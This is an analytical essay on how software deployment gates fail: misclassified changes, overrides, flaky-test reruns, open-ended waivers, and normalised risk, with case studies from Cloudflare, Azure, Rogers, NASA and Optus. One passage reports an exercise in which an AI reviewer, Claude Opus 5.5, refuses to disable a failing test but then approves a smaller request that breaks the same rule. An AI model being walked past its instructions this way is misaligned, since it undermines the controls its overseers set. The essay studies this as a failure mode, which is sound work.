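A change can miss the gate because someone put it in the wrong risk class. A fast channel that suits some changes may also carry others that could have waited. Graham-Cumming lists, among the causes of Cloudflare's 2019 outage, a procedure that let a non-emergency rule go straight to the whole network. The switch-off of a test tool in December 2025 is a clearer example. Engineers judged the change by what the tool did for customers, which was nothing, but the risk depended on what code the killswitch would run. A long record of uneventful releases can also lead people to class a change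 as safer than it is. Classifying changes more carefully helps, as does making the slower channel the default.

The other is delay in repairing a known gap. After the 2019 outage, Cloudflare committed to releasing firewall rules in stages, like its other software, while keeping instant global release for active attacks. The 2025 outages came from a bot-detection file and a killswitch setting, which staged release of firewall rules would not have covered even if Cloudflare had completed that work. Cloudflare later acknowledged that its teams could already roll out configuration gradually before the outages, but that this took each team a lot of work and they did it inconsistently.

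The 17 days between the two 2025 outages are weaker evidence of neglect. Gergely points out in *The Pulse* that staged rollouts for all global configuration could take months to build, and Cloudflare finished its repair programme in April 2026. A temporary freeze would have been quicker. Google froze changes to Service Control and manual policy updates as soon as it recovered, but Cloudflare locked down changes to its network only after the December outage. A freeze in November with an exception for urgent security fixes would have let the buffer change through, but someone might have questioned whether the test tool had to be turned off immediately.

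Like Cloudflare, Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, has been slow to make repairs after incidents. Pope and Sillito (2026) studied ten years of its records in *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution*. Changes that followed an incident had a median completion time more than twice that of other changes, although staff treated them as high priority. The work often concerned server configuration and required more investigation and discussion, so the delay may not have been due to neglect. Staff eventually completed most of it. Earlier research that Pope and Sillito review found that organisations tend to favour short-term actions over those that address complex underlying causes.

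Fixing one system also leaves others exposed. On 27 February 2026, eight months after the Service Control outage, a configuration change to the safety-filtering service used by all of Google's Gemini models caused errors for nearly two hours. Google Cloud (2026) promised mandatory validation checkpoints in its rollout process, but did not say how widely the faulty change had spread before anyone noticed.

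The table shows how the causes combined in the five main cases. The judgements about waiting are inferences from the companies' accounts.

| Outage | What went everywhere at once | Could it have waited? | Did the company know of the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, July 2019 | Firewall rule | Yes, it only observed traffic | Yes, as a deliberate choice |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Detection content | Briefly, since it targeted new attacks | No sign of a planned repair |
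| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Quota policy | Probably | No sign of a planned repair |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Bot-detection file | For some minutes | Partly, from the 2019 outage |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Killswitch setting | Yes | Yes, a review was under way |

### The case for fast channels

While a new firewall rule rolls out across a network, attackers can still reach customers who have not installed the underlying fix. AWS's normal rollout takes four or five days, which would be far too slow against an attack that begins within hours. Sending security rules through an unmodified code pipeline would therefore be a mistake.

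But a useful pause can be short. In all three Cloudflare outages, an automated check detected trouble within three minutes of the first failures or of the release. Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes. A ten-minute canary for each change would probably have caught all four faults. It would have had less traffic to check than a network-wide alarm, but it would have shown that only the updated servers were failing. In November 2025, that might have kept Cloudflare from searching for an attacker. A ten-minute canary would still miss faults that build up over hours.

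Even very rare failures matter when there are many changes. Cloudflare handled 476 change requests for its firewall rules in 60 days in 2019, or about 2,900 a year at that rate. If one change in 2,900 could take down the network, releasing them all instantly would cause about one global outage a year. A company may reasonably accept that risk for a rule that stops an attack in progress, but delaying most changes by ten minutes does little harm. Cloudflare concluded that near-instant deployment is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

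Fast channels also shorten outages. In 2019, Cloudflare's traffic recovered within two minutes of engineers disabling the firewall worldwide, and in December 2025 the reversal took about a minute to spread. A rollout lasting hours would have prolonged both outages. Returning to a configuration that was working a few minutes earlier is usually safe. Switching off a component is riskier if the system has never run without it, as Cloudflare found in December.

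Large companies can gate configuration changes. At Meta, every code and configuration change entering production must pass the health checks that KL and colleagues describe. Protection is still uneven because most service owners never changed the generic default check, which may miss faults specific to their service.

Staged configuration rollouts may be too burdensome for smaller companies. Gergely argues that they take a lot of work, have benefits that are hard to see, and slow down every later deployment. A protection that takes less work is to have a program fall back on safe default settings when it receives a configuration it cannot read. Cloudflare judged that this would probably have kept the November fault from affecting any customer.

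## Overrides, waivers and checks that no longer block

A change can fail a deployment gate's checks and still reach users. This happened in October 2025 at Azure Front Door, the Microsoft service that receives users' requests at more than 210 sites worldwide and passes them to customers' applications. In *Azure Front Door*, Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) describe a staged rollout for customers' settings, with health checks at every stage.

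### Two outages at Azure Front Door

On 7 October, a customer's change triggered a software defect that produced incompatible metadata, the internal form of a customer's settings. The protection system blocked it. Two days later, engineers cleaned up the stuck metadata by hand, which bypassed the protection system. The metadata moved past the canary and crashed servers at some of the sites it reached. The impact on availability was about 6% in Europe and 16% in Africa.

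*Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's timeline, lists the start of the cleanup at 07:30 UTC, the first effects on customers at 07:50 and the full recovery of availability at 12:50. It attributes the crashes to a "previously identified" bug, which suggests that someone at Microsoft already knew this metadata could cause them.

The gate had flagged the change, so the failure was in enforcement. Microsoft calls the cleanup a manual override, but its account gives no sign that the engineers thought the block was mistaken. They may have seen the job as tidying up, much as Cloudflare's engineers did when they switched off a test tool two months later.

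On 29 October, another faulty configuration passed every health check. Servers reported success once they had loaded the new settings, but crashed afterwards while freeing the memory that held the old ones. By then the configuration had reached the whole network, and the system had saved it as the "last known good" copy that it uses for automatic rollback. The disruption lasted more than eight hours. ThousandEyes' *Microsoft Azure Front Door Outage Analysis* (2025) found failures scattered across the world, whereas the earlier outage had mainly affected Europe and Africa.

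Stricter rules on overrides would not have prevented the second outage, which was a failure of detection. A longer pause between stages might have prevented it, but would not have helped on 9 October, when the cleanup skipped the stages. Microsoft has since made repairs to address both outages.

In an early statement quoted by The Stack (2025) and InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage*, Microsoft said that in the second outage a software defect "allowed the deployment to bypass safety validations", which would have been a failure of coverage. Seven weeks later, Tiwari and colleagues wrote that the validations had run and passed. Their account is probably more reliable, because they had more time to investigate and can name the step at which the servers crashed.

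### Why people override a gate

More often, people overrule a gate on purpose, because most of its earlier alarms were false. When bad releases are rare, even a fairly accurate gate raises more false alarms than real ones.

Suppose a team makes 1,000 releases, of which 10 are bad. Its gate catches 90% of the bad releases and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. That makes 9 real alarms and about 49 false ones, so only about 15% of alarms are for bad releases. The table changes one assumption at a time.

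| Per 1,000 releases | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| Gate catches 99% of bad releases | 9.9 | 49.5 | 17% |
| Gate wrongly flags 1% of good releases | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |
| 50 releases are bad instead of 10 | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |

Reducing false alarms makes a gate's alarms much more believable, while catching more bad releases hardly helps. The last row implies that the same gate becomes less believable as a team gets better at writing software, because a smaller share of its alarms are real.

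The share of false alarms in the original example is realistic. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) reports a similar share at Google, where 84% of test changes from passing to failing came from flaky tests, which can pass or fail on the same code. Security monitoring can be far worse. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites a security team that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or between two and thirteen a day, were real attacks.

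Now suppose that investigating an alarm takes four hours, so finding one bad release takes about 26. If a bad release takes the engineers only 20 hours to repair, they save time by ignoring every alarm. But if the company and its customers lose the equivalent of 500 hours from each bad release, ignoring all 58 alarms saves 232 hours and loses 4,500. As with emergency paths, a choice that is reasonable for the engineer can cause large losses for everyone else.

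Personal experience makes this worse. If engineers each investigate ten alarms, about one in five of them will find no real fault and may well conclude that the gate is useless.

A high override rate does not prove carelessness. If the team in the example investigated every alarm perfectly, it would still override the gate 85% of the time. The important measure is how many of the nine bad releases it lets through. Careful and careless overrides look the same in the records, so a team can stop investigating without anyone noticing.

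### What ignored alarms cost

Two studies of web browsers suggest that ignoring test failures does substantial harm. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024) describes research by Rahman and Rigby, who found that Firefox users reported dramatically more crashes when developers ignored failures of flaky tests. The link may not be entirely causal, since a team in a hurry might both ignore failures and write worse code.

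The other study, *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (2023), examined Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. Ignoring every failure of a flaky test there would have missed 76% of the real faults that new changes introduced. Each build, or run of the automated process that assembles and tests the software, had about 250 flaky tests on average, but a build with a real fault had only a few tests that revealed it. In three-quarters of the builds with a real fault, every test that revealed it was flaky in other builds.

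### Rerunning a check until it passes

Developers can also get past a failed check by running it again, without formally overriding it. *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers* (2022) cites earlier research reporting that developers take a pass as a sign that nothing has broken, but a failure as a hint to run the test again.

*Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026) measured reruns on GitHub's service for automated checks. Developers reran 3.2% of 4.9 million builds. Of the 52,610 rerun builds it analysed further, 68% were flaky. More than 10,000 of the flaky builds needed multiple reruns, up to 20, before the result changed. Waiting for the final results took a total of about 339 years.

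Rerunning a failed test is sensible after a network glitch and harmless if a fault makes the test fail every time, but it can hide faults that appear only some of the time. Manji reports that a reviewer at the startup found a test that failed three of five runs on the reviewer's own machine but had passed the official check, "green by luck". If a fault makes a test fail 60% of the time, a single run will catch it 60% of the time. A developer willing to run the test up to five times will get a pass 92% of the time, so detection drops to 8%. Chromium expects developers to investigate only failures that persist through five reruns, which is reasonable with 250 flaky tests per build but would miss most faults of this kind.

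A passing rerun can also hide an earlier failure, because GitHub's API returns only the latest attempt at a check by default. Manji had to request every attempt to avoid missing these failures.

Developers also dismiss failures by blaming them on someone else's change. Huang, da Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?*, examined 77,354 build failures in seven open-source projects. Developers' comments on 10,316 of them (13%) contained words such as "unrelated" or "irrelevant". In one case from the Hive database project, developers took about 19 hours to decide that the failures were unrelated to their update and that they would go ahead. The median delay was four to five hours, although much of that was probably spent waiting.

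Developers are often right that their own change did not cause a failure, because when many people change the same code at once, one person's mistake can fail everyone's builds. But a test that is already failing cannot reveal a second fault, so a new change may break the same feature unnoticed. Huang and colleagues also point out that developers may check their own work less carefully if the build always seems to be failing.

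### Checks that run but cannot stop a release

A project on GitHub chooses which checks a change must pass before developers can merge it into the shared code. The other checks are advisory, so developers can merge a change despite a failure. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that, for changes AI agents proposed to GitHub projects, each additional failed check lowered the odds of acceptance by only about 15%. If a change with no failures had a 75% chance of acceptance, one failed check would reduce that to 72% and three would reduce it to 65%. A check that blocked merging would reduce it to zero. Some of these failures were presumably false alarms, so accepting the change was not always a mistake.

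Making a new check advisory is a good way to try it out, since the team can count its false alarms before letting it block anything. But making an established check advisory because it has become annoying is a poor solution, since everyone can still see it running and may assume that it still protects users.

A check can also fail to block a faulty change because it runs too late. The startup that Manji studied added a test of its database access rules, but the test ran only after a change had been merged. Such a test may lead to a quick repair, but it cannot keep the fault out of the shared code.

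A compulsory check can also become optional for a few seconds. On 29 September 2026, a script at the startup set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds later. Over the next two days, under a recorded emergency change, another script turned off enforcement before each merge and turned it back on immediately afterwards. Anyone who looked at the settings between merges would have seen the gate switched on. Of the 17 changes that entered the main code or production this way, 13 were approved afterwards and four never were.

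While enforcement was off, the merge script was the only check, and it read the wrong status. It recorded four changes as passing the required test, but three had failed it and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge. The test depended on the date and was also failing on the main code that day, so the failures may have been false alarms. The record was still wrong, and an auditor would have had no reason to question it.

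Some conditional approvals take effect before their conditions are met. A reviewer at the startup approved two changes on condition that a particular fix went in. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the changes went ahead without the fix. A reviewer who wants a condition enforced has to withhold approval until it is met.

A reviewer may also refuse one request and then approve a smaller one. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes an exercise in which the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 acted as a reviewer whose instructions forbade changes to tests. It refused to let the release owner disable a failing test, because that would leave the program with no tests. The release owner then proposed removing only the failing line and leaving a note that pointed to a ticket, and the model approved. The check was faulty and removing it harmed nobody,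 but the smaller request broke the same rule as the larger one and seemed acceptable mainly by comparison.

### Suppressed findings

A suppression tells a tool to stop reporting a particular finding. Developers have good reasons to use suppressions. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) gives the example of a code-analysis tool that warned about an unused field and recommended deleting it, which would have broken the program. A later version of the tool corrected this false alarm. Any suppression a developer had added for it would then have had no purpose, but would have stayed in the code unless someone removed it.

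Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks in computer logs. When harmless activity keeps triggering a rule, maintainers can add an exclusion so that the rule ignores it. The maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years.

An exclusion is quick to add, and the person facing the noise has a strong reason to add it. Removing it requires knowing why it was added and whether the reason still applies, and nobody is responsible for checking. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions also persist because people usually review a rule because it has raised an alarm, and an exclusion prevents that alarm.

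An old exclusion may still be sound, since a harmless program can stay harmless for years. But the maintainers do not seem to have prioritized the exclusions that mattered most. Exclusions lasted just as long on rules that were the only protection against a type of attack as on rules backed up by others, although only 71 exclusions were in the first group. An attacker with no special privileges could also satisfy 64% of the path-based exclusions by choosing the right file name.

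These rules are designed to detect intruders, not bad releases, so the exact figures may not apply to deployment gates. But anyone who suppresses a warning to get a release out has much the same incentives.

### Thresholds moved after a failure

Suppose a gate stops any release with an error rate above 1%, and a new release reaches 1.3%. The team could override the gate for this release or raise the threshold to 1.5%. An override affects one release, while the new threshold also admits every later release with an error rate up to 1.5%. Raising the threshold also removes the evidence of an exception, since the records will show these releases as passes. It may still feel more orderly to the team, because the release then passes the gate.

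Some thresholds are too strict. A team can test this by applying the proposed looser threshold to past releases and counting how many bad ones it would have let through. If the only argument for raising the threshold to 1.5% is that today's release scored 1.3%, overriding the gate for that release is more honest than changing the threshold.

A team can also relax a standard by redefining what counts as a failure. SpaceRef describes how workers prepared the space shuttle Columbia for its last flight, in 2003, under new definitions of debris. Removing debris found during work no longer counted as critical. Inspectors repeatedly reported items left behind, and workers lost track of 18 tools.

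### Waivers without an end date

After the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that NASA's list of critical items tracked 5,396 hazards. For 4,222 of them, a failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of these, or 77%, and more than 36% of those waivers had gone ten years without a review.

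NASA granted a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace a component, which may have been unavoidable for a spacecraft designed in the 1970s. But when three-quarters of the most dangerous items have waivers, managers can no longer tell from a waiver that something is unusual. A committee had already warned in 1988 that NASA had few consistent criteria for granting or refusing waivers, and that the justifications seemed biased toward showing that the design was safe.

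After the Columbia accident, NASA reviewed all its waivers, including those for less serious requirements. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* (Kelly, 2005) reports that the number fell from nearly 6,000 to about 500. Many of the discarded waivers covered parts that no longer flew or that NASA had since redesigned, and some were duplicates. Most of the waivers in force in 2003 dated from a clear-out after the Challenger accident.

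The raw count therefore overstated the danger, since thousands of waivers no longer mattered. The large number of waivers also made the remaining risks harder to see. Investigators of a 1999 engine malfunction had told NASA that the number of waivers, and the way it approved them, made the accepted risks "invisible" to the managers who decided whether to launch. The board added that only the most expert users could use the waiver database well.

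Waivers pile up even if a team grants them at a modest rate. A team that grants 20 a year will have 200 after ten years if none expires. If each one lapses after a year and the team renews half of those that come up, the number settles at about 40. The risks also add up. If each of 100 waivers carries an independent 0.1% chance of a serious failure in a year, the chance of at least one such failure is nearly 10%, which the people who approved the waivers one at a time may never have considered.

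An expiry date can cause trouble too if nobody plans for it. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), a temporary restriction had paused operating system updates for a group of network gateways. When it expired on 30 September 2026, many updates resumed within a short period and overloaded the service that supplies the gateways' settings. Customers had problems for nearly six hours. Although this was a pause rather than a waiver, a company that lets hundreds of waivers expire on the same day could face a similar rush. Warning the owners in advance and spreading out the expiry dates would avoid it.

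### When a waiver is the right decision

A member of the Columbia board told TIME that many of NASA's waivers were legitimate and that every launch would have some. Software releases can also need legitimate waivers. Suppose a fix for a security flaw that attackers are already exploiting makes a service 5% slower than its standard allows. Waiting for a faster version would probably harm users more than the slower responses would, so a waiver makes sense. If the fix had instead failed a test for data loss, the team would need to know how much data was at risk before it could justify a waiver on the same grounds.

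A waiver is justified when releasing now is likely to do less harm than waiting and the team understands the specific failure well enough to compare the two. A lack of problems so far is weak support unless earlier releases tested the same weakness. Reducing the risk in some other way, such as releasing to a few users first, also helps.

The waiver should cover a named release or a short period, and someone should be responsible for removing the need for it. The waiver for the slow security fix might last two weeks, with a particular engineer responsible for restoring the speed. If the team cannot meet the date, it has to justify the waiver again, using what it has learned since.

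The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended giving control of requirements and waivers to an independent technical authority rather than to the managers responsible for cost and schedule. Warwick, in FlightGlobal, quotes board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." In the US Navy's submarine safety programme, managers already needed approval from both the technical authority and the organisation that checks compliance before they could adapt a requirement.

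The board also pointed to the Aerospace Corporation, which independently verifies launches for the US Air Force. Launches under that arrangement failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. The board credited the independent checks, but the two groups probably differed in other ways, such as their rockets and budgets.

A small software company can't set up a separate authority, but it can require approval from someone who isn't responsible for the release date. That person needs enough technical knowledge to challenge the request, or the approval will become a formality too. If they grant the same waiver every month, the team should fix the underlying problem or openly change the requirement.

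## How uneventful releases make skipped checks seem safe

A team that skips a check and sees no harm has only a weak reason to think the check was unnecessary, because most releases go well whether or not anyone checks them. Suppose one release in 100 is bad and a gate would stop 72% of the bad ones, like the gate in good order described earlier. Over 20 releases, a team that uses the gate has a 95% chance of no trouble, and a team that skips it has an 82% chance. Most teams that skip the gate will therefore see nothing go wrong in those 20 releases, and may feel that they saved time and lost nothing.

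Over several years, the same reasoning can lead an organisation to accept risks it would have rejected at the start. Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger is the best-known account of this.

### Challenger's O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Its booster rockets were built in segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, were meant to keep hot gas from leaking through each joint, but one joint failed to seal on that cold morning.

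In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan traced NASA's decisions about these joints back to the 1970s and found a repeating sequence. Engineers noticed a warning sign, acknowledged the added risk, analysed it and officially judged it acceptable. The shuttle then flew and came back safely, and the engineers used the damage they had accepted as the baseline for judging later damage.

After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eaten about 0.05 inches into a primary ring 0.28 inches thick. The design did not allow for any erosion, but the engineers concluded that a ring with this much damage would still seal, and the flights continued. In 1983, NASA waived its requirement for a dependable backup at these joints, because tests had shown that the second ring might not hold.

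By early 1985, officials were treating the damage as evidence of safety. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, described their reasoning in an appendix to its 1986 report. On a flight in January 1985, erosion had reached a third of a ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so erosion meant something was wrong. The claimed margin also depended on the next flight resembling the last. On a flight that April, a primary ring in a different joint eroded by more than its radius and never sealed, and the gas reached the backup ring.

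NASA responded in July 1985, when Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, placed a launch constraint on later flights. This gate forbade a launch until someone had fixed the problem or formally justified flying with it. Mulloy waived the constraint for each of the next six flights, all of which returned safely, and then for Challenger. The commission found that senior officials responsible for the launch had not known about the constraint or the waivers.

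### Rule-breaking and practical drift

Vaughan began the research suspecting that managers had broken rules to keep to the schedule, but concluded that they had followed the rules. NASA's procedures allowed a manager to waive a constraint, and the paperwork was in order. People who knowingly break a rule still recognize it as the rule, and they usually have something to hide. NASA's engineers recorded the damage, discussed it at formal reviews and believed their own conclusions, so an auditor looking for concealed violations would have found few.

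Practical drift is the gradual departure of everyday work from written procedures, without any official decision. The term comes from *Friendly Fire* (2000) by Scott Snook, a US Army officer who studied how two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. During nearly three years of operations without such an accident, each group had adapted the procedures to its own work. Helicopter crews, for example, stayed on one radio frequency after entering a zone where the fighters used another. Each change made sense for the group that made it, and each group assumed that the others were still following the plan. The mismatch became dangerous only when the fighters had to identify the helicopters.

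A software company could end up skipping its load tests, which check how a program handles heavy traffic, in any of these ways. A review board might vote to stop requiring them after a quiet year, which would be normalization if the board knew that its own standard required them. One team might stop running them because it believed another team did, which would be drift. Or an engineer might report a test that never took place. The vote would appear in the board's minutes, but someone would have to watch the teams at work to discover the drift.

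### Rogers' network upgrade

In the summer of 2022, the Canadian telecoms company Rogers was upgrading the core of its network in seven phases. An algorithm rated the risk of each change, and the rating determined how much scrutiny the change received. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), written for Canada's telecoms regulator, explains that the algorithm counted earlier successes in a change's favour. Rogers rated the first change High and later ones Medium. By the sixth phase, after five without trouble, the rating had fallen to Low. At that level, a change did not need extra scrutiny, approval from more senior staff or a laboratory test.

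At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July, staff deleted a filter from the routers that feed the core while tidying up the configuration. The filter had limited the routing information that these routers passed on. Without it, the core routers received far more than they could process and began to fail within two minutes. More than 12 million customers lost mobile, internet or telephone service, and many could not reach emergency services. Full recovery took until the next morning.

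Engineers needed about 14 hours to find the cause. They had lost remote access to their equipment and had made several changes that night. One of the two causes they suspected was a change that Rogers had already recorded as "Completed – No Issues". The label meant only that nobody had noticed an issue so far, but the risk algorithm counted such results as evidence of safety.

Xona Partners judged that the Low rating went against industry norms, under which a change to this kind of filter needs close scrutiny and a laboratory test. The test might still have missed the fault, because reproducing it would have required sending the laboratory's core routers a realistic volume of routes, and laboratories often fail to match a live network. A senior engineer reviewing the change might have asked what the filter was for. A limit on how much routing information the core routers would accept could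 also have prevented the failure, even if reviewers had missed the problem, but Rogers had not set one.

Rogers has since replaced the algorithm. Xona Partners found that the new one would have rated the change High, because it treats changes of this type as restricted. The new algorithm also lowers a change's rating after laboratory testing. A good laboratory result is a better reason to lower the rating than a successful earlier phase, because only the laboratory test exercises the change itself.

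The old algorithm is a clear example because it was a written version of reasoning that people usually leave unstated. CrowdStrike reasoned similarly when it cited earlier deployments that had never used the faulty input.

### How much a run of successes proves

If every trial has the same chance *p* of failing, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A run of successes makes high values of *p* implausible. By convention, statisticians often draw the line at the value of *p* that would produce such a run only 5% of the time. This gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

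**upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)**

| Successes in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of such a run if one trial in ten fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (Rogers' earlier phases) | 45% | 59% |
| 6 (shuttle flights under the waived constraint) | 39% | 53% |
| 15 (Optus' earlier upgrades, described below) | 18% | 21% |
| 59 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 299 | 1% | Almost zero |

The first row shows only that five successes cannot, by themselves, rule out a failure rate as high as 45%. It is not an estimate of the chance that Rogers' sixth phase would fail. Rogers' engineers presumably had other grounds for expecting a much lower rate, such as their experience with the equipment. But the algorithm lowered the rating because of the successes, and five successes are common even when one change in ten brings down a network.

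The calculation also overstates how much Rogers could infer from its earlier successes, because the phases were different pieces of work. Success in one phase is good evidence about another only for the risks they share. Suppose a phase has a 4% risk from things common to all the phases, such as the staff and their tools, and a 6% risk from its own particular change. Even if the earlier successes proved that the common risk was zero, the total would only fall from just under 10% to 6%. For a step that nobody has tried, *n* is zero and the upper bound is 100%.

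Past success can still justify a lighter check. If a script has renewed a security certificate 300 times without failing, in the same way and on the same kind of server, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%, and requiring a committee to approve the next renewal would waste the committee's time. Teams rely on this reasoning when they pre-approve routine changes. The reasoning no longer holds when the script, the server or the surrounding system changes, so the team needs to know which conditions its record covers.

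Uneventful trials can even reveal a danger if someone compares the conditions. On the night before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued that cold might stop the rings in the booster joints from sealing. They compared only the flights with damaged rings, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The presidential commission later included the flights without damage and found that rings had been damaged on three of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or above, and on all four flights at 63°F or below. The forecast for Challenger's joints was about 30°F, far colder than on any earlier flight. The successful flights had seemed to show that the shuttle was safe in general, when together they were evidence that it was safer in warm weather.

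### Experiments on near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in harm but did not. In principle, it should make people more careful, because it shows that the danger is real. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested whether it does in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008).

In one experiment, participants rated a fictional manager of an uncrewed space mission who, short of time, had skipped a peer review and the investigation of a possible design flaw. Each participant read one of three endings, and the manager's decisions were identical in all three. In the success, the spacecraft worked. In the near miss, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft kept working because it happened to be favorably aligned with the sun. In the failure, the alignment was unlucky and the flaw destroyed the mission. Participants rated the manager about as highly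 after the near miss as after the success, and much lower after the failure.

In another experiment, participants controlling a simulated Mars rover had to choose between driving on and waiting, with a dust storm in the forecast. Those who learned that the rover had come through similar conditions unharmed were more willing to drive, although everyone received the same odds of damage. If the odds are known, past survival does not change the risk from the next storm. With a 40% chance of losing the rover in each storm, about one rover in five would survive three storms by luck, and it would still face a 40% risk in the fourth.

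In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people relaxed after a near miss that looked like a disaster avoided, but became more cautious when the details stressed how nearly the disaster had happened. A postmortem that reads "no customer impact" may therefore encourage the next team to take the same chance, while one that reads "the fault reached the canary, and would have stopped all payments an hour later" may discourage them.

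These were short exercises with little at stake, so they cannot show how an engineering group behaves over years. They do show that the bias can arise without a deadline, a demanding manager or a reputation to protect. The experiments also made the near miss visible, whereas a team may never learn how close a real release came to causing an outage and will then record it as a success.

### Optus' sixteenth firewall

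In 2025, the Australian telecoms company Optus was upgrading the software on 18 firewalls. The first fifteen upgrades succeeded. The sixteenth, which engineers began shortly after midnight on 18 September at an exchange in South Australia, blocked many calls to Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number. Manekar and Lahiri (2025) reported in *Inquiry into deadly Optus emergency call outage found failures in firewall upgrade* that 605 callers tried to reach emergency services during an outage of almost 14 hours. About 75% could not connect, and two of the failed calls were linked to deaths.

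Before the upgrade, engineers from Nokia, which ran much of the network for Optus, locked a call gateway. A locked gateway accepts no new calls. iTnews' *Optus fast-tracks network operations insourcing from Nokia* quotes Optus explaining that staff should first redirect the traffic to another gateway. The engineers did not do this. Ordinary calls were soon rerouted automatically, but most emergency calls were not.

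The sixteenth upgrade isolated the firewall without diverting its traffic. As far as the published accounts show, nobody in the programme had tried that before, so the fifteen earlier successes were no evidence that it was safe. They would have put an upper bound of 18% on the failure rate if all the upgrades had been alike. In all six earlier upgrades of this type of firewall, engineers had left the equipment in service and locked nothing, according to the review that Optus commissioned from Kerry Schott, an infrastructure executive. Lorin Hochstein quotes the passage in a commentary for Surfing Complexity, *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus*. Optus also had customer-facing firewalls, which do normally need to be isolated, with their traffic diverted, according to TelSoc, an Australian telecoms association that reprinted a detailed summary of the review.

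There is little sign that past success made the engineers careless about the procedure itself. An Optus engineer had doubts about it and chose to isolate the firewall "to err on the side of caution". If the team had repeated what had worked six times, the emergency calls would probably have gone through.

Complacency is a more plausible explanation for the weak checks around the upgrade. Nokia classified the work as both urgent and "no impact", which let it skip a deeper engineering review. The firewall was also listed as low risk, so the change never reached the senior change advisory board. When an alert fired minutes after the work began, Nokia's engineers attributed it to the upgrade. After another alert, Optus asked whether the upgrade was responsible, but nobody investigated further. A series of trouble-free upgrades could have encouraged all of these judgements, but so could a badly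 kept equipment list or long experience of harmless alerts during maintenance. TelSoc's summary does not establish which of these mattered.

An older change also contributed. Optus had cut the time a phone spends trying to place an emergency call before looking for an alternative, from 600 seconds to 10. Some phones could not reconnect after a failed call, and the shorter wait was meant to let them retry sooner. During the outage, it appears to have made phones less likely to connect through another company's network. Normal operation could not have revealed this, because the setting had this effect only when part of the network failed in an unusual way.

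### Carelessness or working conditions

Schott identified at least ten mistakes, including engineers missing project meetings and staff overlooking a rise in failed calls after the work. She attributed them solely to "a lack of care about a critical service" and poor discipline in following procedures. She later told a Senate inquiry that Optus had a "culture of carelessness", according to *Minister, when it comes to calling triple zero*, a statement by opposition senator Sarah Henderson. Information Age reported that Optus' chief executive, Stephen Rue, had already told the inquiry that the outage was "totally personnel failure" and not a failure of design or controls.

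Hochstein replied that the engineers had followed the procedure they were given, and that the procedure was wrong. Nokia had selected a document from 2022 that did not include diverting the traffic. Three colleagues reviewed it without noticing the missing step. The engineer on duty then followed it exactly, and the review counted this as one of the ten mistakes.

Hochstein goes too far in arguing that none of the ten mistakes involved a failure to follow process. Rue told the Senate that staff had not followed control steps, and required members of an engineering team missed a key planning meeting. But Hochstein is right about the central error. Schott wrote in the review that Nokia's reasons for choosing the 2022 document were "unclear", which makes it hard to justify the claim that only a lack of care could explain the choice. Some evidence suggests that people were taking care, since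 an engineer added a precaution and Nokia checked with Optus that it should lock the gateway.

In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason recommends a substitution test, which asks whether someone else with the same training would probably have done the same thing in the same situation. Since three reviewers overlooked the missing step, the answer for that error is probably yes, unless each of them was relying on the others. For the alerts, the answer depends on how often similar alerts had been harmless during earlier upgrades, which is not in any of the published accounts. If 19 out of 20 had been harmless, most engineers would probably have ignored the next one too.

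Schott also examined working conditions. According to TelSoc's summary, she describes poor morale in Nokia's offshore operations, which might discourage staff from challenging errors. She also describes a risk department that had lacked people and authority. Optus' internal auditors had already found many of the problems the review identified, but did not have enough standing to make managers act on them. This is hard to reconcile with Rue's claim that the controls had not failed.

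Optus' board announced penalties for individuals, up to dismissal, much as Salesforce had disciplined its engineer after the 2021 outage. A union official told Information Age that the people at the top should answer for the failure instead. Some individual penalties may be fair, for instance if someone knew an alert was serious and ignored it. But dismissing an engineer who followed the 2022 document would leave the document in place for others to follow.

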